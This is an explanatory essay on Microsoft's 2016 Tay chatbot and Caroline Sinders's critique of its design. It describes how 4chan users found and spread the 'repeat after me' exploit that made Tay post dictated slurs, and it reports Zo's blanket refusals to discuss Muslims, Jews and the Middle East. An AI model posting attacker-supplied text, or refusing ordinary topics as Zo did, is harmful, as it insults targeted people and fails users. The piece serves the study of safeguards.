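# Caroline Sinders's essay "Microsoft's Tay Is an Example of Bad Design"

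## What happened to Tay in March 2016

Tay was an experimental English-language chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew after about 16 hours. It posted and replied automatically in the voice of a 19-year-old American woman, and by the time it was withdrawn it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. On 24 March the designer Caroline Sinders published an essay on Medium, "Microsoft's Tay Is an Example of Bad Design", in which she blamed Tay's output on choices Microsoft had made. Reports from that week disagree about why Tay behaved as it did.

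### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's Technology and Research group made Tay with the team behind the company's search engine, Bing. On Tay's official page, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), they described its purpose as research on "conversational understanding" and its audience as Americans aged 18 to 24. People could talk to Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay also captioned photographs. When Lili Cheng, a 51-year-old Microsoft director whose team worked on chatbots, sent it a selfie, it replied "cougar in the room", according to an interview Microsoft published the following month.

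A program like this starts from a corpus, the text its makers use to build or train it. Microsoft described Tay's as "relevant public data", which the team had anonymised and filtered, plus material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. On launch day, *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) noted that the comedians' influence was obvious. When a user asked who had created it, Tay replied that it was a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab, "what u would call my parents". Vanian also noted that the company gave no details of the AI techniques involved.

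Tay was then supposed to improve through use. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," the Microsoft researcher Kati London said before the release, in an interview in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

Microsoft had reason to expect a friendly reception. In 2014 it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China. Millions of young people there messaged it, often after a break-up or the loss of a job, and often told it that they loved it, according to a New York Times report cited in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) reports some 40 million XiaoIce users, while Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reports 40 million followers on the social network Weibo, of whom 15 million chatted with it. Microsoft presented Tay as a test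 of whether such a bot would appeal in "a radically different cultural environment".

Vanian pointed out that XiaoIce took its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who set out to feed it abuse. Twitter had no such policing, so Microsoft could infer little from XiaoIce's clean record about how a similar bot would fare among hostile users.

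### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay sent its first tweet, "hellooooooo" to the world, at 1:14 p.m., according to TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016). TechCabal is Nigerian, so this is probably Lagos time, or 8:14 a.m. on the US East Coast. Much of what followed was harmless. Tay asked people for selfies, told them it loved them and used slang ten years out of date. The reporter at Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* found the inoffensive tweets "pretty funny", though often off the subject.

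Hostile users organised on /pol/, the politics section of the anonymous message board 4chan, where users provoke strangers for fun. The best record of their timing comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the blog of Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University. Thomas searched the board and found that the first thread about Tay opened at 11:00 a.m. For hours, users there abused the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that the command "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever words the user dictated. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

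Thomas doesn't give a time zone, but in any of the mainland US zones, this discovery falls in the second half of Tay's run. Word spread to 8chan, a similar board, and BuzzFeed News reported that other people saw the results and joined in. A Washington Post report from that week, archived in the public AI Incident Database, also attributed what Tay became partly to trolls from /pol/.

By 24 March, when MIT Technology Review published *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), Tay had gathered over 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute over 16 hours. A fraction of the tweets were offensive. These included Nazi material, conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, and abuse of women, and screenshots of them spread far beyond Tay's followers.

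Microsoft began deleting tweets and blocked users who had prompted them. Shortly after midnight on Thursday, 24 March, Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". That is consistent with a launch shortly after eight in the morning and the 16 hours that most accounts give. In one statement to the press that day, Microsoft said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In another, which Quartz printed, it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", and it repeated that explanation in its apology of 25 March. A spokesperson would not confirm to Quartz that any particular tweet was genuine.

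### Dictated text, undictated answers and canned replies

Much of the argument about Tay turns on where the offensive words came from, and they did not all come from one place.

Users dictated many of Tay's offensive tweets. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user supplied a sentence and Tay posted it. BuzzFeed News reported on one user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark and failed, because the bot answered that it did not comment on such things. The user then succeeded with "repeat after me". A screenshot showing only the final tweet made the words look like Tay's own.

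Tay also gave offensive answers that users had not dictated. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism" (reproduced in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*). Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and saw no "repeat after me" before it. Thomas thought it looked like a common fault in programs that generate sentences, with Tay linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attaching them to the wrong man. MIT Technology Review's own writer teased Tay for failing to say whether it preferred Taylor Swift's music or Katy Perry's, and got a crude sexual remark about Swift in reply.

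It is harder to say how much of the offensive output was dictated. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), reported looking through tens of thousands of tweets and finding that dictation was almost always the cause, but the sample published in the post was small and, in its words, "non-random". By contrast, Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* held that Tay itself had generated some of the raciest tweets, but gave no examples. The Verge searched the 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words, while some of the weirder ones had come unprompted. The evidence suggests that most of the offensive output was dictated, but not all of it. None of these accounts gives a count, and a reliable one would be difficult to make now because Microsoft deleted so many tweets.

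Tay also had canned replies, which are answers written in advance for a bot to give when certain topics come up. They usually go with a blacklist, a list of words or topics that a bot must not use or must answer only in a prepared way. Ars Technica reported that Tay gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Tay therefore had some filters when Microsoft released it, contrary to some early reports. Sources inside the company told BuzzFeed News that these included filters for vulgarity and similar content.

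Gamergate seems to have been another such topic. It was an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry that began in 2014. Its supporters presented it as a protest about ethics in games journalism. The first target was the game developer Zoe Quinn, who received a great deal of abuse and many threats after a former partner published accusations about Quinn's private life. When asked about Gamergate, Tay told several users in almost identical words that it "sux" and that "all genders are equal and should be treated fairly". Thomas took this for a rule that Microsoft had written against trolls. The Washington Post's reporter suspected instead that staff had started to edit Tay's tweets during the day, so the reply may not have been there at launch.

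Regardless of when Microsoft added the rule, it did not protect Quinn, the first person Gamergate harmed. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that one of Tay's tweets called Quinn a "whore". Quinn posted a screenshot with the comment "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me."

### What remains unknown about how Tay learned

There is little evidence that users taught Tay to be racist, although that is the version of the story most people know. Tay used people's responses to refine its model of conversation, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), and BuzzFeed News wrote that it absorbed hate speech until it began to produce more on its own. Microsoft's slogan about getting smarter encouraged this reading. Thomas at first claimed that phrases users dictated entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations, but retracted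 this in an update after searching and finding no case of it. Quartz also thought it unclear how much Tay had "learned" from the abuse.

Microsoft never explained what it meant by "learning". Tay may have added users' words to a shared pool that it drew on to answer everyone. It may instead have adapted to each person separately, since Vanian's launch-day report mentions that Tay would record its conversations with users in order to tailor its speech to them. In that case, a troll's abuse would mainly have affected Tay's replies to that troll. Insults that users had not dictated could also have arisen without any learning from users. Popular Science supposed that the words came from the data on which Microsoft had trained Tay, and MIT Technology Review stated that this data was "a bunch of nasty tweets", though Microsoft had not released it for anyone to check. Ingram suggested, more simply,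 that Tay repeated people's statements back to them to keep a conversation going, as the early chatbot SmarterChild had done.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft built "repeat after me" into Tay on purpose. BuzzFeed News called it a game. A 2019 account from IEEE Spectrum, also in the AI Incident Database, describes it as a built-in function. Thomas reasoned that a conversational system would not pick up such a blunt command by itself, and guessed that developers had written it as a rule for their own use and forgotten to remove it.

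In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas went further and traced the rule to ALICE, a free chatbot that programmers script as a list of patterns and responses. A public copy of ALICE's rules did contain an entry for "repeat after me", but the scripted reply was an instruction to stop playing word games. When Thomas typed the phrase into a live version of ALICE, the reply was three dots. Only a different command, "repeat this", returned the user's words. The find shows that chatbots had long used commands of this type, but not that Tay ran on ALICE's rules. Ottenheimer nevertheless called it "scientific proof", although Thomas acknowledged having no access to Tay's code and possibly being wrong.

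Microsoft could have ended the discussion, but it referred only to "a vulnerability" and "a critical oversight" without saying what either was. A deliberate feature is still the most likely explanation, because the command worked so reliably for so many different people, but that is an inference from Tay's behaviour.

### The accidental return

Tay came back on 30 March. It tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then fell into a loop, replying to itself and other accounts with "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. According to Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, the messages swamped the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft told CNBC that it had put Tay online by mistake during testing. It stopped the bot and made the account private, and by 31 March the public could no longer see Tay's tweets.

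## What Sinders argued

Caroline Sinders published her essay the day before Microsoft apologised for Tay. Its subtitle is "or Why Interaction Design Matters, and so does QA-ing". Interaction design means deciding how people will use a product and how it will respond to them. QA, or quality assurance, means testing a product for faults before release. This account of the essay relies on quotations and summaries by other writers.

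### A designer who studied harassment

When Tay went online, Sinders worked for a competitor of Microsoft, as a user researcher at IBM Watson, the part of IBM that sold AI software to businesses. In *Designing Civility*, a talk from late 2016, she said she had spent almost two years there working on natural-language software and chatbot design. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) calls her a professor of computer science, but her degrees were in photography and interactive media.

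Outside that job she studied online harassment. In The Good Robot's *Gamergate, Harassment and Feminist Design with Caroline Sinders*, she recalled making video games for fun as a graduate student and knowing many of the people Gamergate attacked. She interviewed victims and watched the harassers' forums without announcing herself. She told Köerner (2018), in *Caroline Sinders on how talking to people improves your work*, that Gamergate supporters eventually turned on her too and had a police SWAT team sent to her mother's house.

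Four months before Tay's release, Sinders (2015) asked in *Designing Consent into Social Networks* whether a system's design, more than the language people use on it, makes harassment possible. She thought design affected how far abuse spread and whether victims could do anything about it, though she did not think it could cure misogyny or racism.

### The argument of the essay

Her argument starts from the premise that people test the limits of a new machine. Harvard's student case on Tay links to the essay where it says that users like to "kick the tires" of AI systems. Sinders later made a similar observation about Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, which received a great deal of sexual abuse from users. She said in *Designing Civility* that a staff member had to go through the logs and tell managers that Cortana had no way to answer, and the team then worked on one. "People like to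 push at the edges of things," Sinders said, and they continue if they meet no resistance.

This testing was likely to turn nasty on Twitter. In the passage quoted in Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, Sinders said the site had "a whole history of harassment, especially against women", and called Microsoft's decision to put a talking bot there "a large oversight". She had Gamergate in mind, since the same passage mentions Tay "being taught to harass people like Zoe Quinn".

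Microsoft had taken some precautions. New America, citing the essay, reports that Tay had prepared answers about Eric Garner. Thomas, on Exploring Possibility Space, summed up the essay's complaint as "inadequate black list". Whoever wrote the prepared answers knew that some subjects were dangerous for a bot, so Microsoft could hardly claim that it had never considered the problem.

Sinders concluded that a bot that "can be taught to be racist" has "a design flaw", and she told its maker "that's on you". By writing "taught", she assumes that Tay learned its racism from users, which is still an open question because users seem to have dictated most of its offensive tweets. Harvard's *Tay*, a second student case, cites the essay in a passage about both the "repeat after me" command and the lack of a filter on what Tay learned from. Her conclusion holds whether users taught Tay or dictated its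 tweets, because Microsoft had released a bot whose public posts strangers could control.

In *Microsoft's racist chatbot Tay highlights how far AI is from being truly intelligent*, Glance (2016) took the essay to mean that Tay's developers should have anticipated the outcome and protected against it. Glance also faulted them for testing too little and not understanding the range of communities on the internet.

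### Features and bugs

Sinders wrote that Tay's racism and harassment were features, not bugs, "because they are in your public-facing and user-interacting software". In software, a bug is unintended behaviour and a feature is something the makers meant to offer.

Sinders was making a point about responsibility. Her claim is false if taken literally, since nobody at Microsoft wanted Tay to praise Hitler, and she herself called the racism "accidental". But the people who use a product, or whom it insults, have to deal with whatever the company released, whether or not the company intended it. Calling the worst parts bugs lets the company talk about them as though they were separate from the thing it built.

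Thomas thought the main cause was a bug, a leftover "repeat after me" command that testers should have found and removed. Exploring Possibility Space lists Sinders's essay among commentaries on "additional problems". The two explanations are compatible, and her subtitle also asks for better testing, but they lead to different fixes. On Thomas's account, Microsoft could have prevented the worst of the output by deleting that command, but on Sinders's account, Tay would still have had too few protected subjects and would still have been talking in public to people who wanted to break it.

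In the Ftrain passage, Sinders also mistakenly wrote that Tay talked to people "only on Twitter". People could talk to it on Kik and GroupMe too. This matters little to her argument, because the offensive posts that made the news were tweets, and Twitter was where strangers could see them and join in. But it leaves out a useful comparison. If Tay behaved better on Kik and GroupMe, that would support her view that the platform mattered, but if it behaved just as badly there, more of the fault would lie with the bot itself.

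### Where a bot speaks

Sinders took the argument further in a conversation with three bot makers, which the online magazine Autostraddle published on 9 April. Darius Kazemi was an internet artist. Allison Parrish, a programmer and poet, had made @everyword, which tweeted English words one at a time for seven years and attracted over 100,000 followers. The third, who went by thricedotted, was a graduate student in natural language processing and had made several Twitter bots, including one that invented portmanteau words.

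Sinders said that a bot's location can create interactions its makers never intended. A bot inside a website is very different from one on Twitter or Slack, where many people talk at once and the bot can tag them.

Parrish had already had an unwanted encounter of this kind. According to the newsletter Exolymph, Parrish shared a tweet that mentioned Tay's account before the worst of Tay's output appeared, and Tay replied. Parrish found the reply annoying and blocked the account.

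In the roundtable, Parrish argued that the bad words themselves were not the problem with Tay, because threats and insults depend on the intention behind them, which can't be read reliably from a text. A program has only the words, plus whatever context its makers can turn into data. Parrish concluded that nobody can build a program that always produces harmless language, or should release a bot with Tay's range and expect to "set it and forget it".

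This is a problem for the essay's complaint about the blacklist. A longer list would have stopped more tweets about Hitler, but no list of words will catch a harmful message written in harmless words. Sinders herself gave an example in *Designing Civility*. The drug-company executive Martin Shkreli quoted a tweet by a woman with far fewer followers, mocked her, and added that no one else should do so. Sinders thought that software looking for hostile language would probably have let the post through, though it sent a crowd of abusive followers to the woman's account.

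According to thricedotted, the problem was that people expected machine learning to spare programmers from writing a bot's replies by hand, but programmers still had to engineer "the shape of the intended interactions".

Kazemi suggested that Tay could have attached a note to its tweets explaining how it had learned to say them. Kazemi compared this to the video game *Half-Life*, whose computer-controlled enemies shouted what they were about to do. Players thought the enemies unusually clever, Kazemi said, although the underlying AI was no great advance. Tay's notes would have spoiled the trolls' screenshots by labeling dictated tweets as dictated. They would have been easy to add to dictated text but much harder to add to anything Tay composed because, as thricedotted pointed out, people could not easily understand what a deep-learning system had learned.

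### Where the words come from

The group discussed the corpus, and Sinders used Reddit as an example. Its boards range from very racist ones to ones about make-up, and each has its own rules, which moderators enforce in their own ways. If a developer trains a bot on all of them without allowing for these differences, the bot will talk like all of them. Sinders complained that discussions of a bot often leave out where its corpus came from and how people produced it. She compared this to treating data from a Fitbit, a wearable step counter, as a measure of health when it measures activity.

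According to thricedotted, the usual way of testing a language program can miss an imbalance in the program's training data. Suppose that 75% of the people in a collection of news articles are men. Developers train the program on part of the collection and test it on the rest. The program does well because the test articles have the same imbalance. A good score therefore shows that the program has matched its corpus, but not whether the corpus was suitable.

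Both thricedotted and Parrish said that no data set is neutral, but they drew different lessons from this. For thricedotted, a program is supposed to learn biases, since a pattern in language is a kind of bias, and the hard part is deciding which ones belong in the model. Parrish said that an "emotional charge" passes from the data to whoever reads the output and that the maker has a duty to reduce it, but did not want people to stop using data for fear of causing offence. Sinders agreed that a maker could use even dangerous material, depending on how they presented it.

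This is hard to apply to Tay because Microsoft disclosed so little about the chatbot's corpus that no outsider could have answered the questions Sinders asked about Reddit.

### Asking what could go wrong

Sinders had learned a method for finding such problems from Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet and taught her at New York University. Whenever students proposed something, Shirky asked what it did and then what could go wrong, and they had to list the ways it could fail or be misused. In her interview with Köerner, Sinders recommended first writing down how the makers would like people to use the product. She also gave one of Shirky's examples: what will the company behind a ride-sharing app do when someone drives the car across a border and sets fire to it?

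Kazemi thought that engineers already worked like this when the danger was physical. Engineering students had to consider whether a device would work in cold weather or under heavy load. They rarely learned to think about its users, and even less often about "the people in proximity to the end user". Zoe Quinn was in that position with Tay, because another user could prompt the bot to target Quinn even if Quinn never talked to it.

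In Parrish's version of the exercise, makers ask who gets to be in the audience. Parrish said that makers who never ask this end up building for people like themselves. thricedotted attributed some of the neglect to limited time, which developers spend on generating grammatical sentences rather than on the harder problem of generating inoffensive ones.

The exercise identifies dangers but does not show how to remove them, as Sinders found with a proposal of her own. In *Designing Civility* she sketched a form that would let people tell Facebook why a photograph of them made them uncomfortable, so that the site could hide it from, for example, their family. She then asked how Gamergate would use it. Its supporters could report every picture posted by the critic Anita Sarkeesian, one of their main targets, and the site would flag them all. Sinders still considered the form a good starting point.

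### The research defence

DW's *A racist machine* reported that Microsoft had called Tay an experiment. Sinders told the others that she had heard people defend the bot for the research it generated. She thought Kazemi's idea of a bot that explained itself would make for more interesting research, especially for the people taking part.

thricedotted called the defence "very lazy". The internet was full of hate speech, and nobody needed a bot to find that out. This is a little unfair, since Microsoft could have learned other things from Tay, such as how a conversational program holds up when thousands of people attack it at once.

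Parrish's objection would hold even if Microsoft had learned a great deal from Tay, because the people Tay insulted had not agreed to be part of an experiment. Other sciences have an established field of research ethics, Parrish said, and their researchers have long known that it is dangerous to think the pursuit of knowledge justifies hurting people.

### How Kazemi fixed Two Headlines

Kazemi's bot Two Headlines shows what it takes to remove a harm from a much simpler program. The bot takes a headline from the front page of Google News and replaces its subject with the subject of another. It might turn a report that the Pope had made Mother Teresa a saint into "The Pope bestows sainthood on Microsoft". Kazemi assumed the output would need no filter because professional news sites don't print slurs in their headlines.

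The bot nevertheless produced jokes such as "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress", which some of its followers enjoyed. Kazemi considered them transphobic because they treat a man in a dress as funny in itself. In *Transphobic joke detection*, Kazemi (2015) estimated that they made up about one joke in 200. A blacklist would not have caught them, since each word is inoffensive on its own and the harm comes from the swap.

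The filter, which Kazemi added in June 2015, works on the two subjects and ignores the rest of the headline:

1. It takes the first word of the original subject and the first word of the replacement, and treats both as first names.
2. It looks up each name in a library that estimates, from American and British records, how likely the name is to be a man's or a woman's.
3. If one name is clearly male and the other clearly female, the bot throws the joke away and makes another.

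If the original headline was about a Jennifer, the filter would stop Bruce Willis from replacing her, but it would let through a name that men and women share, such as Casey.

Kazemi acknowledged that the method is crude. It blocks every swap between a man and a woman, even in headlines with no dress and no "her". It once blocked a swap of "Star Wars" for "Sean Combs" because it classified "Star" as a woman's name. It also appears to let through any subject that begins with a word missing from the library, such as a job title. Kazemi was willing to lose ten jokes that might have been good to stop one that was definitely bad. If one joke in 200 were bad, the bot would lose a twentieth of its output, which matters little because it can make another joke.

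Parrish was grateful for the filter, and said that without it she could not have been part of the bot's audience. But Kazemi had not foreseen the problem. The bot had been posting these jokes for some time before he dealt with them, he had put off doing so, and his post announcing the filter ends with an apology. So Two Headlines is a better example of a maker taking responsibility than of Shirky's exercise.

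Two Headlines was also far easier to repair than Tay. Kazemi distinguished "closed" bots, such as @everyword, which can say only a fixed set of things, from "open" ones, which take in material from outside. Two Headlines was open, but its material came from professional editors, it did not reply to anyone, and it had only one kind of joke, so Kazemi could describe the offensive version of that joke in a few lines of code. Tay took its prompts from anyone on Twitter and could reply on almost any subject. To protect it in the same way, Microsoft would have needed a separate rule for every kind of insult users could think of.

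## Could Microsoft have foreseen and prevented it?

In Microsoft's apology of 25 March 2016, Peter Lee, a corporate vice-president in its research division, said the company had prepared for abuse generally but missed one specific attack.

### Microsoft's account

In Microsoft's post, Lee wrote that the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay. Once comfortable with the results, the team wanted a bigger audience. In a passage reprinted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Trust Tay's Trespasses*, Lee called Twitter the "logical place" to find one. On Twitter, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability. Lee admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

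Lee and Sinders agree that Microsoft was responsible and had taken some precautions, but they disagree about how much was wrong. Lee describes a sound product with one vulnerability, which the company was already working to fix. For Sinders, putting a talking bot on Twitter was itself the oversight, so fixing one vulnerability would not have been enough.

Lee's account is hard to test. Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability, as The Next Web (2016) noted at the time, and it never published what its testers had typed or whether it had asked any of them to behave like trolls. Lee also promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent, but the company accidentally put it back online five days later.

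The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) thought the defence failed even if its premises were accepted. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, they argued that any program that changes through contact with the public has this kind of vulnerability. Its developers can't know how it will behave, so they should expect to be surprised and take precautions before release. The ethicists adapted a legal maxim: "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They had published similar warnings since 2008.

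Their argument fits the offensive replies that Tay composed on its own. It is less relevant to the "repeat after me" command, which probably produced most of the bad tweets and was entirely predictable. A tester who typed the command followed by a slur would have found the problem in seconds. If the command was a deliberate feature, as seems likely, Microsoft could have seen the danger without any special theory of learning software.

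### Earlier cases

A Washington Post article from that week, republished by NDTV as *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, described three earlier cases of well-meant programs that had picked up or repeated foul language.

The oldest case involved Watson, the IBM system whose division Sinders later joined. In about 2011, the IBM scientist Eric Brown tried to teach Watson slang by feeding it Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written definitions. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and in tests it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's 35-person team built a filter and removed the dictionary from Watson's memory, according to a passage from *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’* (Lev-Ram, 2013) quoted in New Statesman. Nobody attacked Watson, and it swore only in the laboratory, so the case shows only that a program will reproduce whatever is in its material.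 But Fortune had published the story three years before Tay.

Anthony Garvan's 2014 game Bot or Not? is closer to the popular story about Tay. The game randomly paired players with a person or a bot and asked them to guess which it was. The bot reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan typed "Hi!" and got a racial slur in reply. A handful of players had worked out how the bot learned and flooded it with racist messages. Garvan removed the slurs and changed the game so that it teased anyone who tried to put them back. But he seems to have told this story publicly only on 24 March 2016, when Tay was already offline, so Microsoft can hardly be blamed for not knowing it.

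The strongest precedent is Coca-Cola's #MakeItHappy campaign, launched during the Super Bowl in early 2015. Its software turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text, such as a cat playing the drums or a palm tree in sunglasses (Gayle, 2015, *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt*). The news site Gawker noticed that Coca-Cola's account would post a white-nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that tweeted passages from *Mein Kampf* and tagged them for the campaign, and Coca-Cola republished several before shutting the campaign down.

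Coca-Cola's account had the same weakness as Tay's "repeat after me", because strangers supplied the words and the company's account published them. The incident happened on the same platform 13 months before Tay, to one of the best-known companies in the world, and the press covered it. Coca-Cola's reaction also resembled Microsoft's first statements. In ClickZ's *Coca-Cola Duped Into Tweeting Racist Content*, the company called Gawker's bot "a perfect example of the pervasive online negativity" that it had hoped to counter.

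People who made Twitter bots as a hobby or as art were therefore astonished by Tay. The journalist Sarah Jeong interviewed several of them for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, in an article that Rosenberg (2016) quotes in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*. One of them, thricedotted, told her that Microsoft must have been working with Twitter data for some time and that "surely they knew this shit existed." Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, agreed that Microsoft should have known better, because the "established state of the art was of a higher standard".

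### Blacklists

The easiest safeguard was a list of forbidden words. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quotes the botmaker Parker Higgins as saying that it is easy to stop a bot from using slurs: "You just add one more line." Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported that makers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard.

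Tay did have filters, but Microsoft seems to have applied them to what Tay said in conversation and not to what it repeated, since dictation got an antisemitic remark past them when conversation had not. If so, one more check just before posting would have caught many of the worst tweets. Kazemi had published a free blacklist for this called wordfilter, which checks a finished tweet and discards it if any part matches an entry, whether the bot composed the text or copied it. Such a check would also have caught Tay's answer about Ricky Gervais, which nobody had dictated, provided that the list included "Hitler".

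A keyword filter would not have caught everything. Alex Champandard, who ran a Twitter bot that repainted users' pictures, told Popular Science that "no finite keyword banlist" would solve the problem, though he also thought Microsoft had been naive. He said a list of permitted replies would be safe but would remove the randomness that makes a bot interesting. Rob Dubbin had the same trouble with Olivia Taters, a Twitter bot that imitated a teenage girl. He would add a filter, and the bot would then produce something offensive that got past it, as he explained in the part of Jeong's article quoted by Boing Boing (2016).

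Blacklists also block harmless words. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, examined wordfilter in *Let's Talk About Race* (2018). It searches for strings of letters inside longer words, so an entry meant to catch a slur against Pakistanis also blocks "Pakistan", and one meant to catch a slur against gay people blocks "homogenous". Kazemi had accepted losing a few such words in order to let fewer slurs through. Schlesinger and colleagues replied that Pakistan is a country, and that a bot that can't mention it makes its people and their diaspora invisible.

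They also objected that filtering by a list of words treats racism as contained in those words. They quoted the novelist Gloria Naylor on how Black people in her grandmother's living room had given a racial slur meanings of their own. A filter can't distinguish that use from an insult. They proposed instead to train bots on conversations in which people discuss race well, which they said needed money and labour more than new research.

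Wrongly blocking a word does more harm in a bot that is supposed to answer people than in a joke bot like Two Headlines, because some of those people will be using the word to talk about themselves.

### What happened with Zo

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, showed how serious that drawback could be. It appeared in December 2016 and also spoke in the voice of a teenage girl. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes occasional conversations over more than a year in which Zo refused to discuss Jews, Arabs, Muslims, the Middle East or well-known American politicians, whatever the context.

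When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark about a song played at a bar mitzvah but gave a friendly reply to a mention of going to church on Sunday. If a user kept returning to a forbidden subject, Zo ended the conversation with "like im better than u bye."

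Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation". After the reporter asked for comment, Zo responded somewhat less abruptly to a few terms, which suggests that the company could have set the limits more carefully from the start.

The restrictions also didn't make Zo reliably inoffensive. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "violent". That September, Schlesinger and colleagues talked to it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. When they asked what it thought, it answered "Choctaw", the name of a people from the south-eastern United States. They considered this racist because it treated one Indigenous nation as interchangeable with another. A blacklist would have stopped this answer only if it had barred Zo from naming Indigenous peoples.

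Zo shows that Sinders's complaint about too few protected subjects has no simple remedy. Tay needed better answers on more subjects, and someone had to write them or find a way to generate them. But Zo doesn't prove that Microsoft was right to release Tay with so few limits. Refusing to talk about Islam is unkind to Muslim users, but it is less harmful than publishing Nazi slogans to strangers.

### Vetting what a bot learns

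Another safeguard was to check material before the bot could use it. thricedotted told Jeong that you should never let an algorithm "mindlessly devour a whole bunch of data" that nobody has vetted. Sometimes vetting leads people to give up a project, as Higgins (2016) did in an example from *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*. Higgins had planned a bot based on old popular songs digitised by the New York Public Library, but dropped it after finding that much of the sheet music was extremely racist.

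A bot that learns from its users needs continuous vetting. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, lets a bot remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor must approve anything it learns before it uses it with other people. The company's chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that 4chan users had organised several failed attempts to corrupt its best-known bot, Mitsuku. Kunze was describing her own company's product, but the design does remove the reward for feeding a bot abuse.

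This safeguard would have helped Tay less than people supposed at the time, because a bot can repeat a sentence without learning it. Even if Microsoft had vetted every line in Tay's corpus, Tay would still have posted whatever users typed after "repeat after me".

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who also performed improvised comedy, thought that all such measures failed to address the main problem. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot*, he wrote that Tay "simply had no idea what it was saying". He estimated that full understanding would take a risky 20-year research project, but thought a bot needed only enough knowledge to recognise attempts to manipulate it. Hammond compared this to a performer who hears an obscene suggestion from the audience, claims to have heard "mailbox" and carries on. He was surprised that Microsoft, which had employed improvisational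 comedians on Tay, had not thought of this.

Some companies later built a version of this. Automat, which made bots for businesses, used what it called "troll models" to separate angry customers from people who swore at its bots for fun, and answered the second group with a blank-faced emoji. This is easier to do for a customer-service bot than for Tay, because the designers know roughly what customers will talk about.

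### Fewer topics and a smaller audience

Microsoft could also have limited what Tay could say. Ingram reported that the technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested the company "narrow the scope of replies". Siri and Cortana worked this way, recognising a limited set of tasks and giving prepared answers. But Microsoft wanted to study open conversation, which a narrow bot would not have allowed.

Limiting the audience would have interfered less with the research. Olivia Taters replied only to people who followed it, so everyone it addressed had agreed to hear from a bot. The same rule would have kept Tay from sending unwanted replies to people who had only mentioned it, though its public posts could still have insulted anyone. Miller and colleagues wanted developers to go further and test such software with volunteers in a controlled setting. They thought a university review board, which checks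 research on people before it begins, would probably have objected to Tay.

Microsoft took some of this advice with Zo. According to ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay*, people at first had to request an invitation to test it on Kik, a restriction meant to limit abuse. Microsoft could have done the same with Tay, which already worked on Kik.

Kazemi told Jeong that before launch, Microsoft should have "just run a million iterations of it one day", skimmed the results and redesigned whatever looked bad. That works well for a bot that writes without input from people, but Tay's output depended on what people said to it. The test messages would therefore have had to include the kinds of things that trolls write. It was reasonable to expect that of the testers, given where Microsoft planned to release Tay.

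### Could people have checked the tweets?

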